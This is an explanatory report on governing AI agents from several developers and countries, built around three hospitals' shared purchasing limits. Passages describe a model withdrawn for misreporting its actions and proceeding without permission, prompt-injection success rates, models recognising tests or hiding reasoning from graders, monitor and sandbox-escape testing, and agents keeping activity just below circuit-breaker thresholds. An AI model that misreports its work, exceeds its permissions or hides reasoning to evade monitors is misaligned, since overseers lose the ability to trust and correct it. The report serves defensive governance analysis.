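# Enforcing safety boundaries across AI agents from many developers and many jurisdictions

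## The agents, their builders and the limit to be enforced

AI agents are programs that use a large language model to carry out tasks on someone's behalf, taking many steps without a person approving each one. Companies use them to write code, answer customers and handle purchases, and one company's agent may now deal with an agent that another company runs, sometimes under another country's laws. A company can limit its own agent fairly directly, because it controls the agent's instructions, permissions and off switch. When several companies' agents work together, nobody has that control over the whole group, because no one company built or runs all of them, and the law that binds one company may not apply to another in a different country. Current frameworks for governing AI are not equipped for the risks that arise from these interactions, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New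 Memo*, which announces a paper that grew out of a 2026 workshop with the Brookings Institution.

### What an agent consists of

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study that the Australian government commissioned from Gradient Institute, describes an agent as a language model with two kinds of software around it. The harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to the model. It may also pause for a person's approval. The scaffold supplies tools and extras such as memory. The agent works in a loop, planning a step, acting, observing the outcome and starting again.

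Suppose a purchasing agent is restocking surgical gloves. The model's first output requests the stock figures, and the harness fetches them. The model then uses those figures to draft an order. The supplier replies that one size has run out, and on the next pass through the loop the model requests a substitute. Software that answers once and stops, or that follows a fixed sequence, has no such loop and is not an agent in this sense. Reid and colleagues use "plan" as shorthand for output that one would associate with planning if a person had written it, and do not claim that anything like human thought lies behind it.

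An agent usually involves at least two organisations. The developer builds the model or the agent, and the deployer puts the agent to work and is responsible for its use. If a hospital buys a purchasing agent from a software firm, the hospital is the deployer and the firm is a developer, though the firm may rent the model from a larger company.

### Six layers and their owners

Developers can rent or buy components at every layer of an agent. A mixed stack is a system whose layers belong to different organisations, and most agents in commercial use are at least partly mixed.

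| Layer | What it does | Who typically owns it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces the text that steers each step | A large AI company |
| Agent software | Runs the loop and connects the model to everything else | The model's maker, a specialist vendor or an open-source project |
| Tools | Let the agent read or change something outside itself | Software companies, banks, volunteers, the deployer |
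| Communication protocol | Fixes the form of messages between agents, or between an agent and its tools | A foundation that publishes the specification |
| Hosting | Supplies the computers on which the agent runs | A cloud company or the deployer |
| Data | Gives the agent the records it works with | The deployer, its customers and its business partners |

Ownership is most concentrated at the model layer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agent products, and nearly all rely on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Two agents from rival developers may therefore share a model and its faults. Outsiders have trouble learning how carefully the developers tested these products. No public information was available for 135 of the index's 240 safety-related entries, and only four of the products came with safety evaluations specific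 to the agent.

Tools, by contrast, come from a very large number of publishers. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, covers 177,436 public tools that appeared between November 2024 and February 2026. Their publishers include Anthropic, the work-management company Asana, Griffin Bank and many independent programmers. AI coding assistants helped write 62% of the new tool servers that appeared in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. A deployer that adds a tool to an agent may be relying on code from someone it has no contract with.

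All of the tools in Stein's collection use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. MCP is a common format that agents use to find out what a tool does, call it and receive the result. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, covers interactions between agents. Jones and Blount's *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (2026) illustrates the difference with a restaurant that needs ingredients in a hurry. The restaurant's agent reads the inventory through MCP, then contacts suppliers' agents through A2A. A supplier's agent may take several turns, offer a substitute, or wait for further authorisation before it completes the order.

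An A2A exchange starts from an "agent card", a published description of what an agent can do, how to reach it and what security it requires. Work that takes time becomes a task with its own identifier, which the client can use to follow it until it produces a result. Both protocols now sit with the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation that keeps the specifications out of any single company's control. Neither protocol's core specifies how much an agent may spend or what information it may pass on. A2A leaves such rules to extensions, such as one that carries proof that a buyer authorised a payment. If one side requires an extension, the other must support it before the exchange can go ahead.

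### How often agents of different companies meet

In April 2026 more than 150 organisations supported the A2A protocol, and it was in production use in supply chains, financial services, insurance and IT operations, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026). Consumer products use it too. Huawei's phone assistant, Celia, uses A2A to work with agents inside other companies' apps, and Tencent's WeChat is among the first large apps to connect, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). Both foundations promote the protocol, and the number of supporters is a poor guide to how much traffic it carries.

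Stein's figures come closer to measuring use. Tools that change something, such as by sending an email, editing a file or moving money, rose from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. About half of all use was in the United States, a fifth in Western Europe and a twentieth in China. These figures are based on downloads from package sites that lean towards Western users, and Stein could not observe whether anyone ran a tool after downloading it. They also cover only agents' use of tools, so they show that agents act more on outside systems, but not how often agents act on one another.

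The best evidence suggests that agents from different companies do interact, but that dense networks of them have mostly yet to appear. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups in mid-2026 and found that organisations rarely connect agents to each other by design. Companies that let agents deal with the public mostly give them narrow jobs and strict guardrails. The consultations covered a selection of firms in a fast-moving market, so the findings may soon be out of date.

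### Three hospitals, one supplier and two limits

In an invented example, slightly ahead of current practice, three hospitals in Australia, Germany and Singapore share a budget for certain supplies. Each uses a purchasing agent from a different developer, and all three buy from one supplier, whose own agent takes the orders. Each purchasing agent reads its hospital's stock records through MCP and communicates with the other agents through A2A.

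The hospitals want two safety boundaries. A safety boundary is a stated limit on what a set of agents may do or cause, whether one agent could break it alone or breaking it would take several agents acting together.

Limit A is that the hospitals' joint commitments to the supplier never exceed $90,000. Three orders of $35,000 would together break the limit, although each is below it. An overspend breaks the limit even if an accountant finds and reverses it at the end of the month.

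Limit B is that no patient data reaches the supplier, even in pieces or through another hospital's agent. Unlike limit A, which concerns a sum, it concerns where information ends up. For example, the Singapore agent might send the German agent a patient's implant size and surgery date so that the two can order together, and the German agent might copy both into its order. Or one message to the supplier could contain a ward and a date, and a later one a rare diagnosis, which together identify one person.

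Enforcing either limit requires setting it in terms exact enough to apply, observing what the agents do, having a person or program decide whether a particular action would break it, and being able to stop that action. In a company that runs all its own agents, one department can do all four jobs, and few people would distinguish them.

For the hospitals, the jobs involved in enforcing limit A could easily be divided among four parties. The three finance directors set the limit in a purchasing agreement. Only the supplier receives every order, so its systems hold the full record of commitments. An outside vendor might operate a gateway, which is software between the agents and the systems they reach that applies rules to the traffic, and the gateway might compare the commitments with $90,000. The cloud company that hosts the agent could be responsible for stopping an order, since it can suspend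 the agent.

Under this division, the supplier holds the record but earns more when the hospitals buy more. The hospitals' bank could not enforce limit A in time, because it would see a payment only after a hospital had committed itself to a purchase. The supplier cannot monitor limit B, because it would have to receive the patient data to detect a breach.

The hospitals also cannot watch each other's agents directly. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that A2A treats the agent at the other end as opaque, so a client gets the agent card, a task identifier and the states the task passes through, but cannot see the other agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan. This protects trade secrets and spares each company from adapting to the other's software, but it also means the Australian hospital can learn that the German agent completed a task without learning what it did along the way.

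In some deployments, a separate party already decides what an agent may access. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) describes a feature that lets a company's identity provider, the system that manages its logins, control access to MCP servers. The identity provider can decide whether the German hospital's agent may open the ordering tool, but it doesn't keep a running total of what three hospitals have spent.

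*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) makes a related division of labour. It gives three functions to the shared technical systems that could surround agents: attributing actions to particular agents or users, shaping how agents interact, and detecting and remedying harmful actions. Those functions cover observing, deciding and stopping. The hospitals have to set the limit themselves, and they may disagree about what it should be.

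### Three tiers of governance

How the four jobs can be divided depends on what the organisations behind the agents have agreed. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), in its summary of *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, starts from the premise that individually safe and reliable agents do not necessarily make a safe and reliable system. It adds that when the agents belong to several organisations, no one organisation's controls reach all of them. Reid and colleagues therefore sort deployments into three tiers, according to the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

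Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. At a company's IT help desk, for example, agents sort requests, pass them to the right team and reset passwords, and the company can inspect or shut down any of them.

Governance becomes federated when several organisations accept a shared framework, which they may negotiate among themselves or take from a mediating party such as a marketplace. Reid and colleagues compare it to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine even though it involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, because both countries follow the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization. Their everyday example is a purchasing agent that negotiates with a supplier's agent under a standing agreement. Walmart already uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within bounds that Walmart sets, but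 the suppliers still use people.

Open environments have no common authority. Someone who runs OpenClaw, an open-source agent that appeared in January 2026, can have it check in for a flight or work through a company's customer-service system, but neither side has a register in which to check the other. The deployer has to verify what it can about the agent or organisation at the other end and distrust what it cannot verify.

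A deployer can move between tiers without noticing. A business may build a service agent for human customers and treat it as internal, but when a customer sends their own agent, the business is then connected to software it does not govern. Reid and colleagues also define "organisation" broadly, as any unit with its own governing authority, down to a team within a firm.

The hospitals could fall into any of the tiers. If one health group owned all three, their side of the purchasing would come under singular governance, but the supplier's agent would remain outside it. If the hospitals and the supplier had a common agreement, the arrangement would be federated. If their agents met only through the supplier's public ordering service, with no terms between them, the hospitals would be in an open environment, where limits A and B would bind only those who chose to honour them.

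There are four main views of how to enforce such limits. The first is that each developer should test and guard its own system, so that every agent is safe before it interacts with others. The second is that one body should see the activity of all participants and be able to restrict or halt it. The third is that each interaction should be checked, so that a message or action takes effect only after a rule has allowed it. The fourth is that groups of organisations should accept common rules, keep common records and hold one another to the rules.

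## First view: each developer keeps its own system safe

The simplest way to keep the hospitals' agents within their limits would be to make each developer responsible for its own agent. The firm that built the Australian hospital's agent would test it, add safeguards, monitor it in use and withdraw it if something went wrong. The developers of the other hospitals' agents and the supplier's agent would do the same. Much of the testing of AI models already happens inside the companies that develop them, as Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (2026). Such work is a single-system safety analysis, which assesses one model or agent and its safeguards and covers only what the developer controls.

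### What only the developer can do

A developer holds its model's weights, which are the numbers that determine how the model responds, along with the training data and the results of tests that it may never publish. Customers and regulators don't have access to these by default. OpenAI, for example, runs classifiers on the internal signals of its most capable models for every token (a word or part of a word) they produce. When a classifier flags something, an automated investigator checks the agent's tool use, reasoning and sequence of actions for signs of data theft, destructive acts or attempts to get round safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that a likely breach of a critical security boundary is a false alarm, they should pause the activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training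 run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing it covers. A hospital that rents the model receives only the output, so it could not run such a check.

A developer can also decide not to release a model. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The model did worse than its predecessor at telling users accurately what it had and had not done. According to a *Wall Street Journal* interview quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, it would also push ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools when that might be unsafe. A purchasing agent with that tendency could place an order that nobody had approved. Because OpenAI withheld the model, its customers did not each have to deal with the fault.

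Responsibility is also clearer when it rests with one party. Reid and colleagues describe attribution, or tracing an outcome to whoever caused it, as a simple matter of record-keeping when there is only one agent. With several agents, an investigator may have to reconstruct the chain of events afterwards, and sometimes there is no single fault to find. If every developer has a duty to keep its own agent safe, a hospital at least knows which developer to contact about each agent.

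Finally, one weak component can undo the protection the others provide. Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI models, measured their vulnerability to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Across 15 attacks, the probability of compromise was 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* (2026).

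As a rough illustration, suppose that an attacker tries each hospital's agent once and that the attempts are independent. If all three agents run on Argon, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 1 − 0.977³, or about 7%. If one of them runs on Nemotron instead, the chance is about 95%. Agents that share a model would probably fail together, so the 7% is only a rough estimate. Even so, replacing the weakest agent would reduce the risk far more than any improvement to the other two.

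### What goes into a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. Each one breaks a main claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each, so that a reader can find the weakest step. Because the claim is limited to a given context, a case for an agent that reorders gloves would not cover the same agent once it handled implants and patients' surgery dates.

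OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run on a frontier model. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to predict.

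The documentation covers three technical layers, as the journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes it. They work as a sequence of fallbacks:

1. **Alignment training** should stop the model from learning bad habits. Staff and AI agents look for flawed training tasks that a model could exploit to earn a reward without doing the work. Developers also track whether the model recognises that it is in a test, and set thresholds that block progress if it does so too often.
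2. **Containment** limits the damage if the model learns bad habits anyway. The model runs in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, and testers use saved copies of the model to look for ways out.
3. **Monitoring** should catch what containment misses. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the training run pauses automatically.

Another staff member then writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to respond. The head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist each have a veto. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If a new problem, such as a security hole, undermines the argument, OpenAI should activate a plan to pause every affected run.

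These are mostly rules for producing and challenging evidence, and they do not show that any particular model is safe. They also cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. thezvi calls them a good aspirational list but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, partly because a list of known risks may leave out others. OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a wider process, in which a model has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees and another before it reaches customers. The process relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring during training, and more on alignment and controls on the surrounding system as the model gains access to the outside world.

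When developers release a model, they publish a system card, which is their own account of how they tested the model and what they found. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 follows a similar pattern for each danger of measuring what the model can do, comparing the result with a threshold, and choosing safeguards to match.

Anthropic judges that Opus 5.5 could help make known chemical and biological weapons but falls short of the threshold for novel ones. It bases this on the model doing only modestly better or worse than an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still having several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Anthropic therefore kept the expanded biological safeguards it had used on other recent models.

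On AI research, Anthropic reports no sustained doubling in its pace of development that it can attribute to AI. Whether a developer has crossed a threshold like this can be disputed. When Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November, thezvi objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR, which evaluates AI models, had just estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three times. The estimate was for a different internal model, which thezvi considers reasonably close in capability.

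The card relies on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, for its claim that Opus 5.5 is unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour that its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm. It considers it very unlikely that a model has severe unknown misalignment affecting everything it does, and it expects unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts to do little harm. If any of this is wrong, Anthropic thinks safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe, though it is less sure of that for misalignment that affects everything a model does. It also says it has considered the relevant threats and that the risk of someone deliberately engineering misalignment is low.

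Anthropic bases its claim about pervasive, unknown misalignment on four lines of evidence. It judges such misalignment "unlikely" from its experience with earlier models and from its tests of the current ones, and "somewhat unlikely" from its experience with adversarially designed training and from a review of how it trained these particular models. It combines these judgments into "very unlikely". That conclusion is sound if the four lines are fairly independent, but much weaker if one blind spot could affect them all. All four depend on Anthropic's own methods, and Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could distort both its tests of current models and its experience with earlier ones.

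Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The method deserves credit because new evidence changed the result, but the same company's analysis had produced the earlier, more confident assessment.

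Outsiders are beginning to check such arguments. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four assessors in November 2026. One assessor, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong testing does not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Thezvi welcomes the programme but considers it weaker than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

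### What the hospitals would learn from these documents

None of this applies directly to limits A and B. The Risk Report is about catastrophes, and a $15,000 overspend or one leaked diagnosis is far less serious. It also deals mainly with Anthropic's internal use of its models. One sub-claim covers use by customers, but Anthropic considers catastrophic harm less likely there than in its internal use.

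The firm that turned the model into a purchasing agent would be better placed to make a safety case about orders and patient data. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) holds that frontier developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough, but it leaves out downstream developers, such as this firm, that build products on those systems.

Few such firms publish this kind of evidence. Only four of the 30 products in the latest AI Agent Index, from 2025, had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself. The index covers only public information, so developers may have tested the others privately. A hospital choosing a supplier would still have little evidence to judge by, and even less about the agents its partners had chosen.

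### Seven assumptions and where they fail

Safety cases and system cards work as well as they do because one company builds, tests and runs most of what they cover. None of the assumptions behind them holds in the hospitals' arrangement.

| Assumption | Why it is reasonable for one system | What breaks it in a mixed stack | What the analyst would need instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst knows every component | One company built or chose the parts | Other firms supply models, tools and hosting, and may change them without notice | A current list of parts and versions, with notice of changes |
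| The analyst sees all inputs and outputs | Traffic passes through the developer's own systems | Each company logs its own side, and the other agent's workings stay hidden | Provenance records that travel with the data |
| The analyst can halt the system | The developer controls the computers | Stopping one agent leaves the others running and its past orders in force | An agreed power to stop all the agents, and a way to cancel orders |
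| Tests resemble real use | The developer can reproduce its own product's setting | No developer can assemble the other firms' private agents | A shared test environment with the real agents or close substitutes |
| Other agents are a fixed environment | Users and websites stay much the same during a test | Other agents change their behaviour in response to this one | Tests against agents that adapt, repeated after each update |
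| One legal order applies | One company can track the laws that bind it | Each party has duties under different laws | Terms that fix which rules cover the joint activity |
| Safe parts make a safe whole | One team can design the parts together and test the result | The limit concerns a total or a combination that no single agent holds | An analysis of the whole, including the joint total |

A change to a component can invalidate a safety analysis without anyone noticing. Suppose the German agent's vendor replaces the underlying model with a cheaper one, or a volunteer rewrites the tool that converts euros to dollars. After either change, the agent is no longer the one the vendor tested. OpenAI can promise to pause runs when new information undermines their safety case because it controls those runs and has staff looking for such information. The German hospital may not even hear that the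 conversion tool has changed.

More logging would not necessarily help with limit B. According to *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025), sensitive data can leak even when each model enforces its own access rules, because someone can combine several outputs to reconstruct what the rules protect. If the German agent's developer read every message to the supplier, it might find an implant size and a delivery date, which are ordinary details in an order. To recognize a leak, it would need to know that they came from a Singapore patient's file. Sending the developer every message from every hospital would reveal this, but would also spread the patient data further.

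OpenAI would also be unable to halt its models in time to enforce limit A. Even if OpenAI meets both of its half-hour targets, an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and a pause. Three agents could place their $35,000 orders within seconds, and pausing them afterwards would not cancel the orders. A hospital could set faster rules for its own agent, but it couldn't suspend the other two.

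Realistic testing is difficult even for a company that controls the whole system. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model exposed new kinds of failure that pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built tests from those failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. According to Kumari, Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. Anthropic also tested Opus 5.5's behaviour as an agent without the extra safeguards that it applies in production. Such a test reveals the model's own tendencies, but a hospital would use the model with those safeguards on.

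The number of situations to test grows quickly when several developers are involved. If each of the four agents in the hospital example has three versions in use, there are 81 possible combinations, not counting differences in tools or stock levels.

A test against fixed counterparts may also miss behaviour that develops between agents. Bisconti and colleagues point out that current safeguards assume one model responding to one user, with observable and stable behaviour. When one model's output becomes another's input, small deviations can grow. For example, the supplier's agent might offer a discount on orders above 500 boxes. The Australian agent increases its order to qualify, and the German agent interprets the resulting fall in stock as a shortage and orders early. Neither would do this in a test against a supplier with a fixed price list. The paper presents no experiments of its own,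 but it cites market simulations in which separately aligned agents settled on prices above the competitive level.

The assumption of a single legal order is less fragile than it looks, because one developer can satisfy several legal systems with one set of procedures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers both California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act, and uses "systemic" for the risks that either law covers. One set of procedures is enough there because the same company makes the decisions that those laws regulate. The hospitals, however, have four developers, so a contract would have to settle which of them must meet which country's requirements.

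Agreements between the companies could fix much of this. A contract can require a list of parts, a log, a right to suspend an agent or a joint rehearsal. But even with such a contract, a system made of safe parts may not be safe. Three agents that each respect a $35,000 cap can together break limit A, even when every component works as its developer intended. Reid and colleagues therefore conclude that governance has to apply to the system the agents form.

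A defender of the developer-by-developer approach could answer that the caps were too high, since caps of $30,000 each would keep the three hospitals' total from exceeding $90,000. But somebody has to derive those caps from the joint limit, which already means analysing the three hospitals together. The lower caps would also block a $40,000 order from Singapore even when the other two hospitals had spent nothing. Finding out how far local rules can protect a joint limit will take proofs and experiments on groups of agents.

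### Single-system safety as the floor

Defenders of this view can accept all of these failures and still argue that every other arrangement depends on developers doing this work. Bisconti and colleagues, who criticize the view, call existing safeguards necessary but insufficient. Reid and colleagues also treat single agents as the building blocks of larger systems, but add that controlling even one agent is still an unsolved problem.

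Training provides the best example of this dependence. OpenAI reports that its monitors work better when a model's written reasoning states an intention to cheat than when the reasoning omits it. If the programs that grade a model in training can see its reasoning, the model may learn to hide whatever loses marks. According to the Indian Express, OpenAI recommends keeping the reasoning out of the graders' view. A central overseer or gateway that later relies on an agent's written reasoning would depend on a choice the developer made months earlier. Using one AI model to supervise another does not remove the dependence, since Bisconti and colleagues warn that the supervisor may share the biases of the model it monitors.

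If single-system work is the floor, the hospitals should set conditions that an agent has to meet before it joins their purchasing arrangement. Six follow from the evidence above:

- The developer supplies test results for the exact version in use, with the tools and safeguards that the hospital will have. Results for the underlying model alone are not enough.
- An outside tester measures how often the agent gives way to instructions hidden in incoming messages. The range from 2.3% to 94.3% in Gray Swan's tests is too wide for a hospital to assume a typical figure.
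- The ordering software enforces a spending cap and access rules outside the model, so that they hold whatever the model produces.
- The deployer stores a full record of the agent's actions in a form that nobody can alter.
- A named person can suspend the agent, and it stops automatically if nobody answers an urgent alert within a stated time.
- The developer reports changes and incidents promptly, and repeats the relevant tests after a change.

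OpenAI's guidelines already include versions of several of these for its own training runs, such as write-once records, automatic pauses and prompt notice to affected outsiders. Deployers can also draw on public guidance for single agents, including two sources that Reid and colleagues list: a framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and advice from the Australian Signals Directorate. These would suit two of the three hospitals.

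It is harder to know whether other developers meet the same standard. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that when OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in 2026, it accepted a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable precautions. OpenAI has since proposed that companies show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed capability threshold, but it leaves open how anyone would enforce this. It also suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but its published perplexity scores come from internal code that outsiders cannot check.

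The hospitals would have the same problem on a smaller scale. Each hospital can demand test results from its own vendor, but it has no right to see results from the other hospitals' vendors unless the purchasing agreement grants it.

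## Second view: one body oversees the whole

If one body could see all the hospitals' test results and order records, the hospitals would not need to see one another's. This is called centralised oversight. The operator of a marketplace could oversee the agents that trade there, a national authority could oversee the agents in its country, and an international institution could oversee agents in several countries.

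### Harm that no participant can see

Some harms are patterns across several participants, so nobody who sees only one part can recognise them. Suppose three distributors' agents pass the same 500 boxes of gloves in a circle, each selling to the next at a slightly higher price. Every sale looks ordinary to its buyer and seller. Someone with all three distributors' records could see that the gloves never left the warehouse and that the sales only raised the apparent market price. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, name circular transactions as one pattern that analysing a whole market's trades could expose. Price-fixing among supposedly independent agents is another.

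This kind of harm can happen without anyone planning it. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high just by observing the market. To find evidence of this, an investigator would have to compare prices across sellers and over time, because the agents' messages would contain no agreement to raise them.

The paper's main concern is what groups of agents might become able to do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do any task people routinely do, and most safety research assumes that one developer will build it as a single system. Tomašev and colleagues think AGI could instead emerge from a network of narrower agents that pass work to one another, and they call this patchwork AGI. In their example, one agent finds a company's filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends, and a fourth assigns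 the work and writes the report. None could produce the analysis alone, so a developer who tested each agent separately would miss what the group can do.

A single register also helps when orders arrive at the same time. If the hospitals have already committed $55,000 and two orders of $20,000 arrive in the same second, two separate checkers could each compare one order with the $55,000, approve it, and let the total reach $95,000. A register that handles one order at a time would accept the first, record $75,000 and refuse the second.

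The overseer needs to see only the amount of each order to enforce limit A, but it needs the messages themselves to enforce limit B. Giving it those messages would spread the patient data further, just as sending them all to a developer would. The argument for central oversight is therefore much stronger for limit A.

### A marketplace with an overseer

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade inside a "sandbox economy", a market with controlled connections to the outside world. The design depends on some central parts, including a directory of agents and a shared log. For the hospitals, the overseer would be whoever ran those parts, whether the supplier, the hospitals jointly or an outside company.

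A completely sealed market would be the safest, but gloves ordered through it would never arrive. Tomašev and colleagues therefore favour a permeable sandbox, in which the designers define, monitor and gate every channel in or out. Agents get outside data through approved interfaces instead of browsing the web, and a person checks outputs such as payments before they take effect. The paper acknowledges that the market is useful only because it affects the outside world, and that every channel through which it does so could also carry harm.

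To enter the market, an agent needs a cryptographic identifier that the directory links to its owner's verified legal identity. Any agents it creates are linked to the same owner. If the German hospital's agent started a helper to compare prices, an investigator could trace the helper's actions to the hospital. Each agent also registers a role, such as buyer, which determines the tools and records it can use.

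Transactions and decisions go into a ledger. Participants can add entries, but nobody can remove them. Each entry carries a hash, a short code calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone altered an old order, its hash and all the later ones would no longer match, and anyone with a copy of the latest hash could detect the change. The hashes cannot show that an entry was true, so the supplier could still record a false amount on the day of the order.

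An agent deposits a bond with a neutral holder before it takes on a high-consequence task, so its owner has a financial reason to act responsibly. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, a program transfers the bond to the injured party or to an insurance pool.

The bond must be large enough to deter violations. Suppose the supplier would earn $6,000 from an order above the hospitals' limit and keep the profit even if caught, and the overseer catches half of such orders. The expected penalty is half the bond, so any bond below $12,000 would leave the supplier better off breaking the limit. However, small suppliers may be unable to afford large bonds.

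Circuit breakers are automatic rules that slow or halt activity when a measurement crosses a threshold. Tomašev and colleagues suggest several triggers, including a jump in transaction frequency, one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, and the rapid creation of new tools. The response ranges from a lowest tier, where the system raises the cost of transactions or limits how many requests particular agents can make, to a highest tier, where it pauses all non-essential activity. Analysts then classify the anomaly and contain it if necessary before full operation resumes.

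None of those triggers would protect limit A, because three orders in one afternoon are not a surge. The hospitals would need a breaker that responds to their joint total and acts before an order takes effect. They could, for instance, set these tiers:

| Joint total, including the new order | Response |
|---|---|
| Up to $60,000 | Accept the order |
| Above $60,000 and up to $90,000 | Hold the order for an hour so that the other hospitals can object |
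| Above $90,000 | Refuse the order and alert all three finance directors |

If each hospital ordered $35,000 of supplies, the system would let the first order through, hold the second because it would bring the total to $70,000, and refuse the third.

Finally, monitoring software scans the whole market for concentrations of power, signs of collusion and tight clusters of agents that might be developing a new joint ability. An agent can evade a fixed threshold by keeping its bursts of activity just below the level that trips a breaker. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend changing the measures and hiding them from participants, much as financial auditors do. That makes sense for detecting collusion but not for limit A, because the hospitals have to know their budget to keep to it.

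These mechanisms belong to two of the proposal's four layers, market design and monitoring. The other two are baseline safety for each agent and outside regulation, which covers liability, insurance and international coordination. One baseline requirement is that authorised overseers can stop any agent. A stopped agent may already have handed parts of its task to others, so the system also has to track the work each agent delegates.

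Tomašev and colleagues expect no single measure, including a central overseer, to be enough. They think layered measures would be robust together only if their failures were largely unrelated. They want several independent bodies with the power to investigate and intervene. They also warn that so many agents may contribute to one outcome that centralised oversight "may not be possible". Their design is for a much larger future network of agents, and many of its parts still need development. Nobody has tested it in deployment, so the case for it rests on reasoning and analogies with financial markets.

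### China's identity system for agents

A national authority could require every agent in its territory to register, whichever marketplace it used. China is building a system of this kind. In June 2026 its standards authority announced a series of seven documents, GB/Z 185-2026, on how agents from different vendors should connect. The industry ministry, MIIT, guided the work, which involved more than 70 companies. MIIT's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) explains how identity works under the series:

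1. A registration service provider verifies the agent and creates an account for it.
2. The provider allocates an identity code that belongs to that agent alone, and issues its credentials.
3. Before two agents interact, each one authenticates the other. What they may then do depends on their credentials and on the result.
4. The provider can later suspend, reactivate or revoke the agent's identity.

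Other parts of the series cover how agents describe their abilities, find one another, work together and call tools. MCP and A2A already do some of this, but MIIT says there is no international consensus on them and that they do not fully meet the industry's needs.

The documents are guidance for now. SESEC, a European body that follows Chinese standards, reports in *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) that the standards authority plans to make the identity code standards mandatory after pilot organisations have tested them. Ma (2026) reports in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* that the first pilot organisations, approved in December 2025, include Huawei, Tsinghua University and China Telecom.

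The standards support a wider policy on agents. On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the National Development and Reform Commission and MIIT issued joint guidelines, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The guidelines call for implementing the standards for connecting agents. The University of Hong Kong's *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见* (2026) describes them as a typical top-down approach, with 19 priority scenarios including healthcare, and contrasts this with the bottom-up framework that Singapore published in January 2026.

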